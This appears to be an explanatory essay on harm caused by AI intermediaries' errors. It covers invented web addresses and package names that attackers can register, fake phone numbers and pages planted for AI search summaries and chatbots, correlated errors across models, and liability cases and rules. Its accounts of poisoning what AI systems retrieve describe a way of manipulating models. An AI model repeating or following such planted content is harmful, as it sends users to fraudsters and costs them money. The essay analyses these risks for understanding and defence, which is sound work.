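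People who don't write software can also be given invented web addresses, for example when they ask a chatbot where to log in to their bank. Netcraft, a company that finds fraudulent websites and has them taken down, tested this in 2025. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers asked models from the GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands, using ordinary questions such as a request for help from a user who had lost a bookmark.

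The answers contained 131 hostnames in 97 domains. A domain is the part of an address that somebody registers, such as example.com, and it can contain many hostnames, such as login.example.com. Of the 97 domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft says in its summary that the brands did not control 34 percent of the 131 hostnames, but its breakdown shows that the figure refers to 33 of the 97 domains. The more serious error is its conclusion that more than one in three users could be sent to the wrong site. The test counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so a correct address that appeared in dozens of answers counted the same as a wrong one that appeared in a single answer. If the models gave the correct addresses more often, as seems likely, fewer than a third of users would have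 received a wrong one.

An attacker also could not have taken all 28 of the inactive domains, because some were parked and already had owners. Netcraft doesn't report how many were unregistered. The test still shows that models can answer ordinary questions with addresses that no brand controls. Small banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, probably because training data contains less text about them.

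Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, carried out a much larger study in 2026. It covered 913 brands and used 685,339 prompts to collect 2.1 million different web addresses. Of these, 809,455 did not lead to a working site. Palo Alto's systems also flagged 13,229 addresses, or 0.6 percent, as malicious. The study does not separate addresses the models made up from malicious ones they might have learned from the web.

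These numbers are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see. Unit 42 used two small, cheap models released in April and June 2025, and wrote prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept false premises. In one prompt, it asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace. If no such dashboard exists, the person asking has contributed to the error, like the driver who gives an ambiguous town name. A third of the tests also used a setting that made the models' answers unusually random, which raised the share of nonworking addresses from 35 percent at the most predictable setting to 43 percent.

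Unit 42 sells protection against the danger it describes, and its headline figure deserves particular care. It reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that attackers could claim. But it also classifies the nonworking addresses by which part the model invented:

| Invented part of the address | Share of the 809,455 | Approximate number | Can an outsider register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page on an existing domain | 49.7% | 402,000 | Not normally |
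| A subdomain of an existing domain | 39.5% | 320,000 | Not normally |
| The domain itself | 10.8% | 87,630 | Yes |

Each address contains only one registered or registrable domain, so attackers could register at most 87,630 domains from the 87,630 addresses with invented domains, not 250,000. The number is lower if some addresses share a domain.

One possible explanation is that Unit 42 may have counted invented subdomains as well as domains. About 407,000 addresses contained an invented domain or subdomain, and removing duplicates could plausibly leave 250,000 names. In that case, most of the 250,000 would be subdomains of domains that already have owners, so attackers could not simply register them.

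Alternatively, Unit 42 may have put some addresses in the wrong category. Its examples include made-up subdomains, such as a billing page, of a domain that was unregistered at the time. If it filed many such addresses under "subdomain", the larger figure could be right and 87,630 too low. But Unit 42 defines that category as subdomains of existing domains. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is correct, so it is safest to say that the study found at most 87,630 registrable domains under its own definitions.

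Unit 42 also found evidence that criminals use such domains. On March 8, 2026, its models produced addresses in an unregistered domain that resembled the domain of a national postal service's marketplace. Somebody registered it 23 days later and used it to host a copy of the marketplace that collected payment details. In another case, the models produced a domain 51 days before somebody used it to distribute a malicious Android app in a postal service's name.

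These cases show that models can predict some of the names fraudsters will choose. Unit 42 goes further and interprets the cases as attackers exploiting the models' errors. Its main evidence is that the creator of the marketplace site had used an AI coding assistant. The assistant's files show that it helped build the site, but they don't show that it suggested the address. The domains typically combined a brand with a word such as "login", "app" or "business", and a fraudster could easily think of such a name unaided.

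One of Unit 42's examples supports this simpler explanation. A fraudster registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on April 1, 2025, about 11 months before the models in the study produced it. One of the two models had not yet been released. Fraudsters and models may both arrive at the obvious name because they imitate how real companies name their sites.

Unit 42 doesn't report how many domains on its watch list people registered, so the six cases it describes don't give a rate. With tens of thousands of plausible names on the list, a few would probably match fraudsters' choices by coincidence. Unit 42 also doesn't identify any victim in these cases whom a language model sent to the site. The victims may have arrived through ordinary fraudulent emails or text messages.

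A model that produces a fraudster's address can send people there even if the fraudster chose the address independently of the model. A new domain has no record of abuse, so lists of known malicious sites won't include it yet. A person who reaches such a site usually has to enter a password or download something before any harm occurs, but an AI agent might fetch the page and follow its instructions without anyone seeing the address.

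### Planted phone numbers

A slopsquatter has to predict what a system will invent, but a fraudster who plants a phone number only has to put it where the system is likely to find it and present it as genuine.

Scammers were planting fake customer service numbers in search results before AI search summaries existed. In *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, Ovide (2024) found apparent impostors of Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in a prominent part of Google's ordinary results. A group that knew Google's search system well said they got a bogus business number highlighted there in about 22 minutes.

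Fraudsters have adapted the method to AI summaries. Couch-Friedman reports that they hack institutional websites and upload PDF files designed to attract Google's automated readers while staying hidden from the people who run the sites. Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above some search results) and its chat-like AI Mode have presented the fraudsters' phone numbers as official customer service lines. A user who checks the source may see a respectable institution's web address, so the usual advice to look at the link is less useful.

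The best-documented victim is Alex Rivlin, the Las Vegas businessman who was trying to reach a cruise line to book a shuttle to his ship. He called a number that he said Google's AI Overview had highlighted. The Washington Post reports that the impostor knew the prices and pickup points for the company's shuttles in Venice and answered his questions about fees convincingly. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. He noticed an unfamiliar company name on the charge, but realized he had been cheated only when two more charges appeared the next day. He canceled the card and got the charges reversed.

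The same number also appeared in Google and ChatGPT as the customer service line for other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess, so comparing the two would not have protected Rivlin. Both may well have drawn on the same planted pages, so their agreement was not independent evidence. Similarly, the *Royal Majesty*'s chart could not reveal the GPS error because it was based on the same GPS data.

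Couch-Friedman describes a July 2026 case in which the victim, Marcia Hannon, had already tried the airline's own contact channels. She needed to change flights for six travelers in their 70s and 80s, but the number on their Swiss International Air Lines tickets was disconnected, and after more than an hour in the airline's online chat, her place in the queue had not changed. She then searched Google and called the number it displayed. A supposed agent answered immediately and sent her a form with the airline's logo, which she signed. American Express flagged the resulting $4,500 charge as suspicious and did not approve it.

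Hannon's story leaves it unclear whether the number appeared in an AI summary or an ordinary search result. The safe course is to use the contact details on the ticket, but the story shows that this isn't always possible, and an impostor who answers at once can seem more helpful than the real company.

Neither Rivlin nor Hannon seems to have lost the money, because their card companies reversed or blocked the charges. But Couch-Friedman, who helps travelers with complaints, reports regularly hearing from people who lost thousands of dollars after calling false numbers that Google had recommended. Banks and card companies sometimes refund them, but less often than they used to. There is no reliable total, and many victims may never learn where the number came from.

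Users have reported similar problems with other companies. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) mentions a Reddit user who searched how to correct a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines ticket and got a number whose operators would try to charge hundreds of dollars. Another user found a fraudulent number for British Airways. A third complained that an AI Overview was sending one company's customers to a different, legitimate business. That last error may have been an accident rather than a scam, but a caller could not have told which from the summary.

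Google told The Washington Post that its AI Overviews and search results work well for common customer service searches. It had acted on several of the false numbers the newspaper found and was working on broader improvements for rarer searches. OpenAI said that many of the web pages ChatGPT cited for the cruise number seemed to be gone, and that its answers can take time to update after a website removes abusive content. The British Airways result was correct again three months after the user reported it. Removing a false number helps, but a fraudster can plant another, and callers remain exposed in the meantime.

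Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search were still directing people to fake call centers for airlines, travel platforms and banks.

Attackers can plant other kinds of information in the same way. Netcraft found a fake programming interface for the Solana blockchain that sent users' transactions to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, using GitHub accounts with believable histories. At least five developers copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs of AI assistance, though this is weaker evidence than a record of an assistant recommending the code. Netcraft gives no figure for the money lost.

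Planted information can mislead even people who try to check a claim. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, September 2026) reported allegations that an Oregon man and an accomplice defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million while he posed as a professional football player. According to *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI* (Prada, 2026), federal prosecutors say he filled the web with false claims about himself, which Google's AI then repeated as fact. It isn't clear how much of the alleged $1.3 million fraud depended on the AI summaries, but a woman who doubted his story and searched for his name could have found a summary that confirmed it.

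## How the amount and spread of harm change

A trusted intermediary can make fewer mistakes than its users, yet more mistakes can still go uncaught because people catch a smaller share of its mistakes than of their own. It can also give many people the same wrong answer at once. A small model helps separate these two effects. Its numbers are illustrative, and only the figures attributed to a study are measurements.

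### The break-even error rate

An error does harm only if nobody catches it in time, so what matters is:

uncaught errors per task = error rate × share not caught

| Illustrative figures | Error rate | Share caught | Uncaught errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| User working alone | 5% | 80% | 5% × 0.20 = 1.0% |
| Intermediary | 2% | 30% | 2% × 0.70 = 1.4% |

The intermediary errs less than half as often as the user but leaves 40 percent more errors uncaught. To match the user, it would need an error rate of about 1.43 percent (1.0% ÷ 0.70), which is 29 percent of the user's rate. That ratio depends only on the shares of errors that go uncaught (0.20 ÷ 0.70). Alternatively, the intermediary could keep its 2 percent error rate if people caught half of its errors instead of 30 percent.

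The catch rates are plausible, but no study has measured both rates on the same task. Typists in Pinet and Nozari's study reported a little over two-thirds of their own errors, and students in Skitka's study resisted about a third of the wrong directives.

The share of errors caught also varies from person to person. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review AI-suggested emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. People who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favored automation. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The same intermediary could therefore reduce the number of uncaught errors for one person and increase it for another.

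Total harm may well fall when people use an intermediary. One that erred 1 percent of the time would leave 0.7 percent of tasks with an uncaught error, 30 percent fewer than the user working alone. But an intermediary makes tasks easier, so people may do more of them. In this example, the reduction would disappear if they did 43 percent more tasks.

In the model, all errors are also equally harmful, and the intermediary's errors replace the user's. In practice, users still make some errors of their own. A developer who gets the right package name from an assistant can still mistype it.

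### Independent and shared errors

Suppose 10,000 people each do one task with the intermediary that leaves an uncaught error in 1.4 percent of tasks. The average number of victims is 140 no matter how the errors are related, but that relationship greatly affects the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number tends to be from 140.

If the errors are independent, the number of victims has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.014 × 0.986), or about 12. About 95 percent of the time, the number will be between 117 and 163.

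At the other extreme, one fully shared error has a 1.4 percent chance of harming all 10,000 people and otherwise harms nobody. The average number harmed is still 140, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.014 × 0.986), or about 1,175.

More realistically, everyone gets the same answer, and if it is wrong, each person has a separate 30 percent chance of catching it. Then there is a 2 percent chance of about 7,000 victims, and the standard deviation is about 980. If the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 + 9,999r times as large as with independent errors. Even a correlation of 0.01 therefore raises the standard deviation from 12 to about 118.

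An insurer expects to pay the same number of claims on average whether errors are independent or fully shared. With independent errors, money for 200 claims would almost always be enough. With a fully shared error, the insurer would usually pay nothing but would occasionally have to pay 10,000 claims at once, so it might charge more, cap its payments or refuse to cover the risk.

When an intermediary's errors affect all users at once, a clean record gives its operator only weak evidence of safety. The intermediary has an even chance of serving all 10,000 users 49 times without harming anyone.

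Each user's risk is 1.4 percent in either case. Victims of a shared error may find it easier to identify the cause and prove it, because thousands of others have the same complaint. But they may all need help from the same bank or repair service at once.

### The attacker's return

When errors do harm only by accident, having many people share the same errors changes the spread of harm but not the average harm. An attacker can also raise the average by registering invented package names that would otherwise just cause failed installations. The attacker has reason to choose the names that the most people will try to install.

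If the 10,000 people work alone and make 100 uncaught errors, spread evenly over 500 wrong names, an attacker who registers one of those names will catch 0.2 victims on average. If the people instead use the intermediary, and 84 of its 140 uncaught errors involve the same name, an attacker who registers that name will catch 84 victims, or 420 times as many.

An attack is profitable when the expected number of victims, multiplied by the average gain from each, exceeds the cost of the attack. The victims are those who install the package before the registry removes it. The cost includes finding the name, preparing the package and risking punishment. If each victim is worth $20 and each package costs $100 in effort and risk, the attacker needs more than five victims per package. The scattered name brings in $4, so only the shared name, which brings in $1,680, is profitable.

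This comparison somewhat overstates how much scattered errors protect users. Uploads are free, so an attacker could register all 500 wrong names and catch all 100 victims. Scattering helps only to the extent that each extra package takes work or makes the registry more likely to notice. With a shared error, the attacker needs only one inconspicuous package.

It is also unusual for one name to attract 60 percent of the errors. In Churilov's data, the names invented by all five models appeared an average of 26 times each, compared with 1.7 times for the other invented names. Some of that gap follows from the definition, since a name invented by all five models must appear at least five times. Even 26 appearances are only 0.4 percent of the mentions of invented names. With that share, registering one such name would catch about 0.6 of the 140 victims, which is three times as many as a scattered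 name would catch but far fewer than the 84 expected at 60 percent.

However, Churilov's prompts covered thousands of different programming questions. Errors could be much more concentrated among people who ask the same question, because models often repeat an invented name when given the same prompt. The attacker's gain therefore depends heavily on finding a question that many people ask.

### Human errors cluster too

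The general argument is that as errors move from users to an intermediary, the risk becomes more concentrated, more predictable and less within the user's control. Many people can receive the same error, and an attacker can query the intermediary to find out what that error will be. Users can make fewer typing errors by slowing down, but they can't lower a model's error rate. They can only catch more of its errors or choose another intermediary.

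However, people also make similar mistakes to one another, and typosquatting depends on this. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan note that people's errors are correlated because they share a culture, biases and information. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate physically attractive candidates. If ten of the 100 typing errors in the model were the same misspelling, registering it would catch ten victims instead of 0.2.

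The argument holds only if intermediaries' errors cluster more than people's own. In support, Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study of text labeling, which found that errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's suggestions than when they did all the labeling themselves. A single adviser used by everyone would plausibly have the same effect, although it would be weaker with language models because they give different answers to the same question.

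### Whether different models fail together

Using models from several companies would spread the risk if the models made different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

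both wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model is wrong 10 percent of the time and another 5 percent, and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5 percent of the time. A second opinion could then expose nine-tenths of the better model's errors. If the better model errs only where the other also errs, both are wrong 5 percent of the time, and a second opinion could expose none of the better model's errors.

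Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce how often both accepted a false claim. They inferred the models' judgments from their internal activity, using two methods. With the first, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they still jointly accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With the second, pairs from different families did slightly worse, jointly accepting 8.9 percent against 8.4 percent.

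Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

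Jo, Garg and Raghavan object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that such comparisons ignore how hard each question is. Two models can both fail on hard questions without having anything else in common. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank greatly and sometimes became slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI models, any mistake those models shared made the question look hard, and the correlation nearly vanished. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that they can't tell whether the models fail independently or are so alike that the method misses the correlation.

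This dispute matters little to a user seeking a second opinion, because two models that fail on the same hard questions still fail together. It matters more when we compare models with people, because if people also find those questions hard, they would have made many of the same errors without the intermediary.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 19 kinds of simple task. The kinds people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. Counting objects in pictures, for example, was easy for people but among the hardest tasks for models. However, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the figure may not apply to everyday requests. Human errors also clustered, with three of four people naming a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

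Comparing models in pairs can understate how often a large group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, but the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 percent. Chen explains the gap with a statistical model in which each problem has probability π of being one that every language model gets wrong. On the other problems, each language model errs independently with probability a. The chance that all m models are wrong is then π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

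If π is 1 percent and a is 10 percent, for example, two models are both wrong about 2 percent of the time. With five models, all five are wrong almost exactly 1 percent of the time, and adding more can't bring the rate below 1 percent.

Chen's result rests on only 17 problems that every model failed. The effect disappeared on multiple-choice science questions, where the models never all failed the same question. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed the same ten. Requests for a package or a route rarely come with a list of options, so the open-ended results seem more relevant.

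Even when all the models are wrong, they may give different wrong answers, and an attacker with one package needs them to give the same wrong name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of entries to data-science contests, reports that AI coding assistants appear to be making programming style and conventions more uniform while people's overall approaches remain varied. A package name is more like a convention than an overall approach, so models may be more likely to give the same wrong name than the same wrong solution.

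### What research on hiring shows

Much of the theory about shared errors concerns employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other, and each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people overall with their separate evaluators.

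This happens because the firm that hires second gets the next name on the same imperfect list, while a separate evaluator would supply new information. The proof relies on the firms competing for candidates. Two developers can install the same package without depriving each other of it, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it shows that a tool can be the best choice for each user and still be worse for the group as a whole.

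In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure outcome homogenization, the tendency of several systems that judge people to fail the same individuals. They divide the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 10 percent of people independently, all three would be expected to fail the same 0.1 percent. If the actual share is 1 percent, the measure is 10.

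In one set of experiments, systems trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than systems trained on separate samples, although their error rates were nearly identical. A company that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. Results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model. In the image experiments, systems trained from scratch shared more failures than systems built on a common model, so sharing a component doesn't always make errors more alike.

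Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

These are good arguments about hiring, but the first depends on a fixed number of jobs. Wrong directions and malicious packages have no such limit and can harm all 10,000 users or none. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture could exclude more people where the same choice can win any number of times, as with film awards, and they leave medicine to future work.

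### Correcting a shared error

One advantage of a shared error is that somebody may be able to correct it for everyone at once. Suppose a wrong answer would harm 140 people at a steady rate over 100 days. If the operator fixes it after ten days, it harms only 14. No single fix would prevent 140 different typing errors by 140 people. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that faults such as discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines the outcomes.

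The benefit of correcting an error depends on how quickly somebody notices it and acts. A correction after ten days prevents no harm if all of it occurs on the first day. An error can also remain after someone reports it. If the allegations about the Snow Creek bridge are right, Google had a correct report for two years and the map still showed the road.

Widespread reliance on one intermediary can delay the discovery of its mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options, each person taking whichever had given better results so far. When everyone learned from the same record, a run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups with separate records identified the better option more often. Likewise, if every driver follows the same recommended route, nobody may discover a safer one. A few people who ignore the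 recommendation can prevent this, and people will usually notice an error that does obvious damage anyway.

A correction may also miss some copies of an error, such as the copied instruction files that contained react-codeshift. A registry can still protect developers, whichever model they use, by blocking the name itself, as npm does with its placeholders.

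## Who can prevent the error and who is responsible for it

When npm blocks an invented package name, it prevents harm from an error it did not make. The party that introduced an error may not be the one that could have prevented the harm most easily, and neither may be the one that should bear the loss.

Suppose an AI assistant invents a package name, an attacker registers it, and a developer installs the package and loses a week's work. The assistant introduced the error. If the registry had known about the name, it could probably have prevented the harm with the least effort, because one person can block a name in a few minutes. If 10,000 developers each spent a minute checking the name instead, it would take them about 167 hours in total. The attacker should bear the loss, having meant to cause it.

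Attackers are hard to find, so somebody else usually bears the loss. Economists and lawyers often favor placing it on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because having to pay gives that party a reason to prevent it next time. But a free registry that had to pay for every malicious package might stop accepting packages from strangers. In practice, the dispute is mostly between the user and the operator, the company that runs the intermediary.

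### The case for holding the user responsible

The argument against the user has four premises:

1. The user had the last chance to check the answer before acting on it.
2. A disclaimer had warned the user that answers could be wrong.
3. The user could have checked the answer at a reasonable cost.
4. People who ignore a warning and skip a reasonable check should bear the loss that follows.

The user usually does have the last chance to notice an intermediary's error, but it may be a poor one. If the allegations about the Snow Creek bridge are right, Philip Paxson's last chance to notice Google's error came in the dark and the rain. People who hand a task to a coding agent may have no chance to notice its errors.

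A disclaimer that accompanies every answer doesn't identify which answers the user should check, and general warnings seem to change behavior little. Disclaimers also cost the operator almost nothing, so if one were enough to shift the loss to the user, the operator would have less reason to reduce its errors.

The third premise matters most. It holds for a developer who could easily have seen that a package was two days old, but not for someone who would need the knowledge they were asking for in order to check the answer. Even quick checks can take a lot of time when someone gets a hundred answers a day.

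The argument still has some force, because the user often knows what depends on the answer. An operator may not know whether a command will run on a spare laptop or a hospital's server. Users who received full compensation for every wrong answer would also have less reason to check important answers.

### The case for holding the operator responsible

The case against the operator also has four premises:

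1. Only the operator can lower the intermediary's error rate.
2. The operator invited people to rely on the intermediary.
3. The operator receives reports from many users, so it can spot errors that a single user could not.
4. A company that invites reliance and is best able to reduce errors should pay for the harm they do.

The first premise is roughly right about the error rate, but registries, banks and users can all reduce the harm from errors. Two companies may also share the operator's role. An airline that runs a chatbot on another company's model can restrict which questions the chatbot answers, but only the model's maker can retrain the model.

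Some operators invite more reliance than others. When someone asks about an airline's refunds, the airline's own help service invites more reliance than a general chatbot does. User reports help less than they might because the operator has to verify them, since a fraudster could report a company's real phone number as wrong. But a report that a bridge has collapsed is specific and fairly easy to confirm, so an operator has little excuse for ignoring it.

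Making operators pay for every error could also drive useful services off the market. An intermediary may leave its users with fewer errors than they would make alone, but it will still miss some. If its operator had to pay for every error it missed and earned nothing for those it prevented, it might shut the service down and leave people worse off. The operator could raise its price to cover the claims, but that is difficult if the service is free.

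One compromise is to make operators pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. This protects careful operators, but it leaves some victims without compensation, and the others have to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't inspect.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may hold a human operator responsible for an automated system that the operator had limited control over. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

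One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that led to the shutdown and kept the reactor running.

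Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's organization, but it too stressed that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions in isolation from those of the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. This is a good objection to the argument that whoever had the last chance to check is responsible, which can turn any user into a crumple zone. For example, a hospital could require a doctor to approve every AI recommendation, allow ten seconds for each, and then blame the doctor for the errors that got through.

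But the nearest human sometimes has enough control to deserve part of the blame. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* heard reports from his lookouts and did nothing, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading gauge. Deciding whether someone is a crumple zone requires knowing what information they had, how long they had to use it and whether they could refuse to follow the machine.

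### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that passengers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied on time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

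The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all five elements required for negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was wrong or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there.

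Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or how Moffatt could have known which part was right. It awarded $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in all with interest and fees. (The decision contains two addition errors of its own. Using its figures for each flight, the damages should have been $670.88.)

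The ruling is a weak guide to how other cases will end. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, and in a 2024 post to a mailing list for lawyers, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The tribunal did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot before finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Air Canada did not say what kind of system the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence, and a better-prepared company might do better with a disclaimer.

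A Georgia court gave more weight to disclaimers in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. The journalist did not believe or publish it, so nobody relied on the error, whereas the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* had spent money because of a chatbot's mistake.

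### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers are held responsible when they file documents that cite court decisions invented by an AI system. According to Blanchard and colleagues, courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for this, treating the false citations as failures of professional verification rather than excusable tool errors.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and it said yes, but that was not an independent check. The lawyers also stood by the decisions after the court questioned them. The judge did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held them responsible for the accuracy of what they filed.

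The lawyers were responsible in a way Moffatt was not, mainly because other people were relying on them. Their client and the court expected them to have read the cases they cited, and they had the training and the databases to do so. A lawyer who files an invented citation is a trusted intermediary passing on another intermediary's error. Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own policy, and owed nobody a duty to verify the answer. Ease of checking doesn't explain the difference, because the lawyers could have checked easily but Moffatt could have checked even more easily, with the correct rule one click away.

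On this reasoning, a developer who installs a bad package on a personal laptop is more like Moffatt, and one who ships it to customers is more like the lawyers. A doctor is also like the lawyers, but a lawyer can confirm in minutes that a case exists, while a suspicious spot on a scan may require another test. Strict duties can also backfire, as with the radiologists who felt legally compelled to follow up marks they doubted.

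### The EU's new product liability rules

Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was negligent. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, requires an injured person to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Article 5 gives a right to compensation to "any natural person who suffers damage caused by a defective product" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*). The directive extends the rules to software, and its recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024).

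Several changes make it easier to claim compensation. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, courts may presume a defect when an "obvious malfunction" causes damage during foreseeable use. They may also presume a defect or its link to the damage if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulties and shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can be liable for failing to provide security updates after the sale. Compensation covers physical damage, psychological harm, and the loss or corruption of data.

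The directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the client. Moffatt's claim would therefore fail under the directive, and so would the claim of a traveler who paid a fake cruise line. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so many developers who install malicious packages at work would get nothing for their lost files.

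It is less clear whether wrong advice makes a chatbot defective. Recital 13 also excludes information as such from the definition of a product. A manufacturer could argue that a wrong answer is only information, like a mistake in a book. The injured person could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. That reply seems stronger for a navigation system that routes a car over a missing bridge than for a chatbot that recommends a bad hike, but courts will have to decide which wrong answers count as product defects.

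Manufacturers in most countries will also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense should be hard to use for invented names in general, since the problem is well known, but a manufacturer might still argue that it could not have foreseen a particular answer.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 8. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The laws will differ somewhat; Finland's draft, for example, omits the defense for undiscoverable defects.

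The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, before it became law. In October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. One member compared AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The charger comparison fits an agent that deletes files well, but it fits advice less well because advice does harm only if somebody acts on it.

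### Whether a protector's mistake is worse

People may want operators to pay partly because harm from something they trusted feels worse than the same harm from another source. The psychologist Jonathan Koehler and the marketing researcher Andrew Gershoff call the tendency to avoid such harm "betrayal aversion". *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes Koehler and Gershoff's original experiment, in which people chose between two cars that were identical except for their air bags. In a serious accident, the first car carried a 2 percent risk of death. The second carried a 1 percent risk, plus a 0.01 percent risk that the air bag itself would kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

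Most people chose the first car, according to Newsday, even though 200 of every 10,000 people in serious accidents would die in it, compared with 101 in the second car, including one killed by the air bag. When the researchers attributed the extra risk to other factors that increased the force of the air bag, most people chose the second car.

Koehler and Gershoff found the same pattern with smoke alarms. According to The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011), most participants preferred an alarm with a 2 percent risk of death in a fire to one with a 1 percent risk plus an added 0.01 percent because its wiring sometimes started fires.

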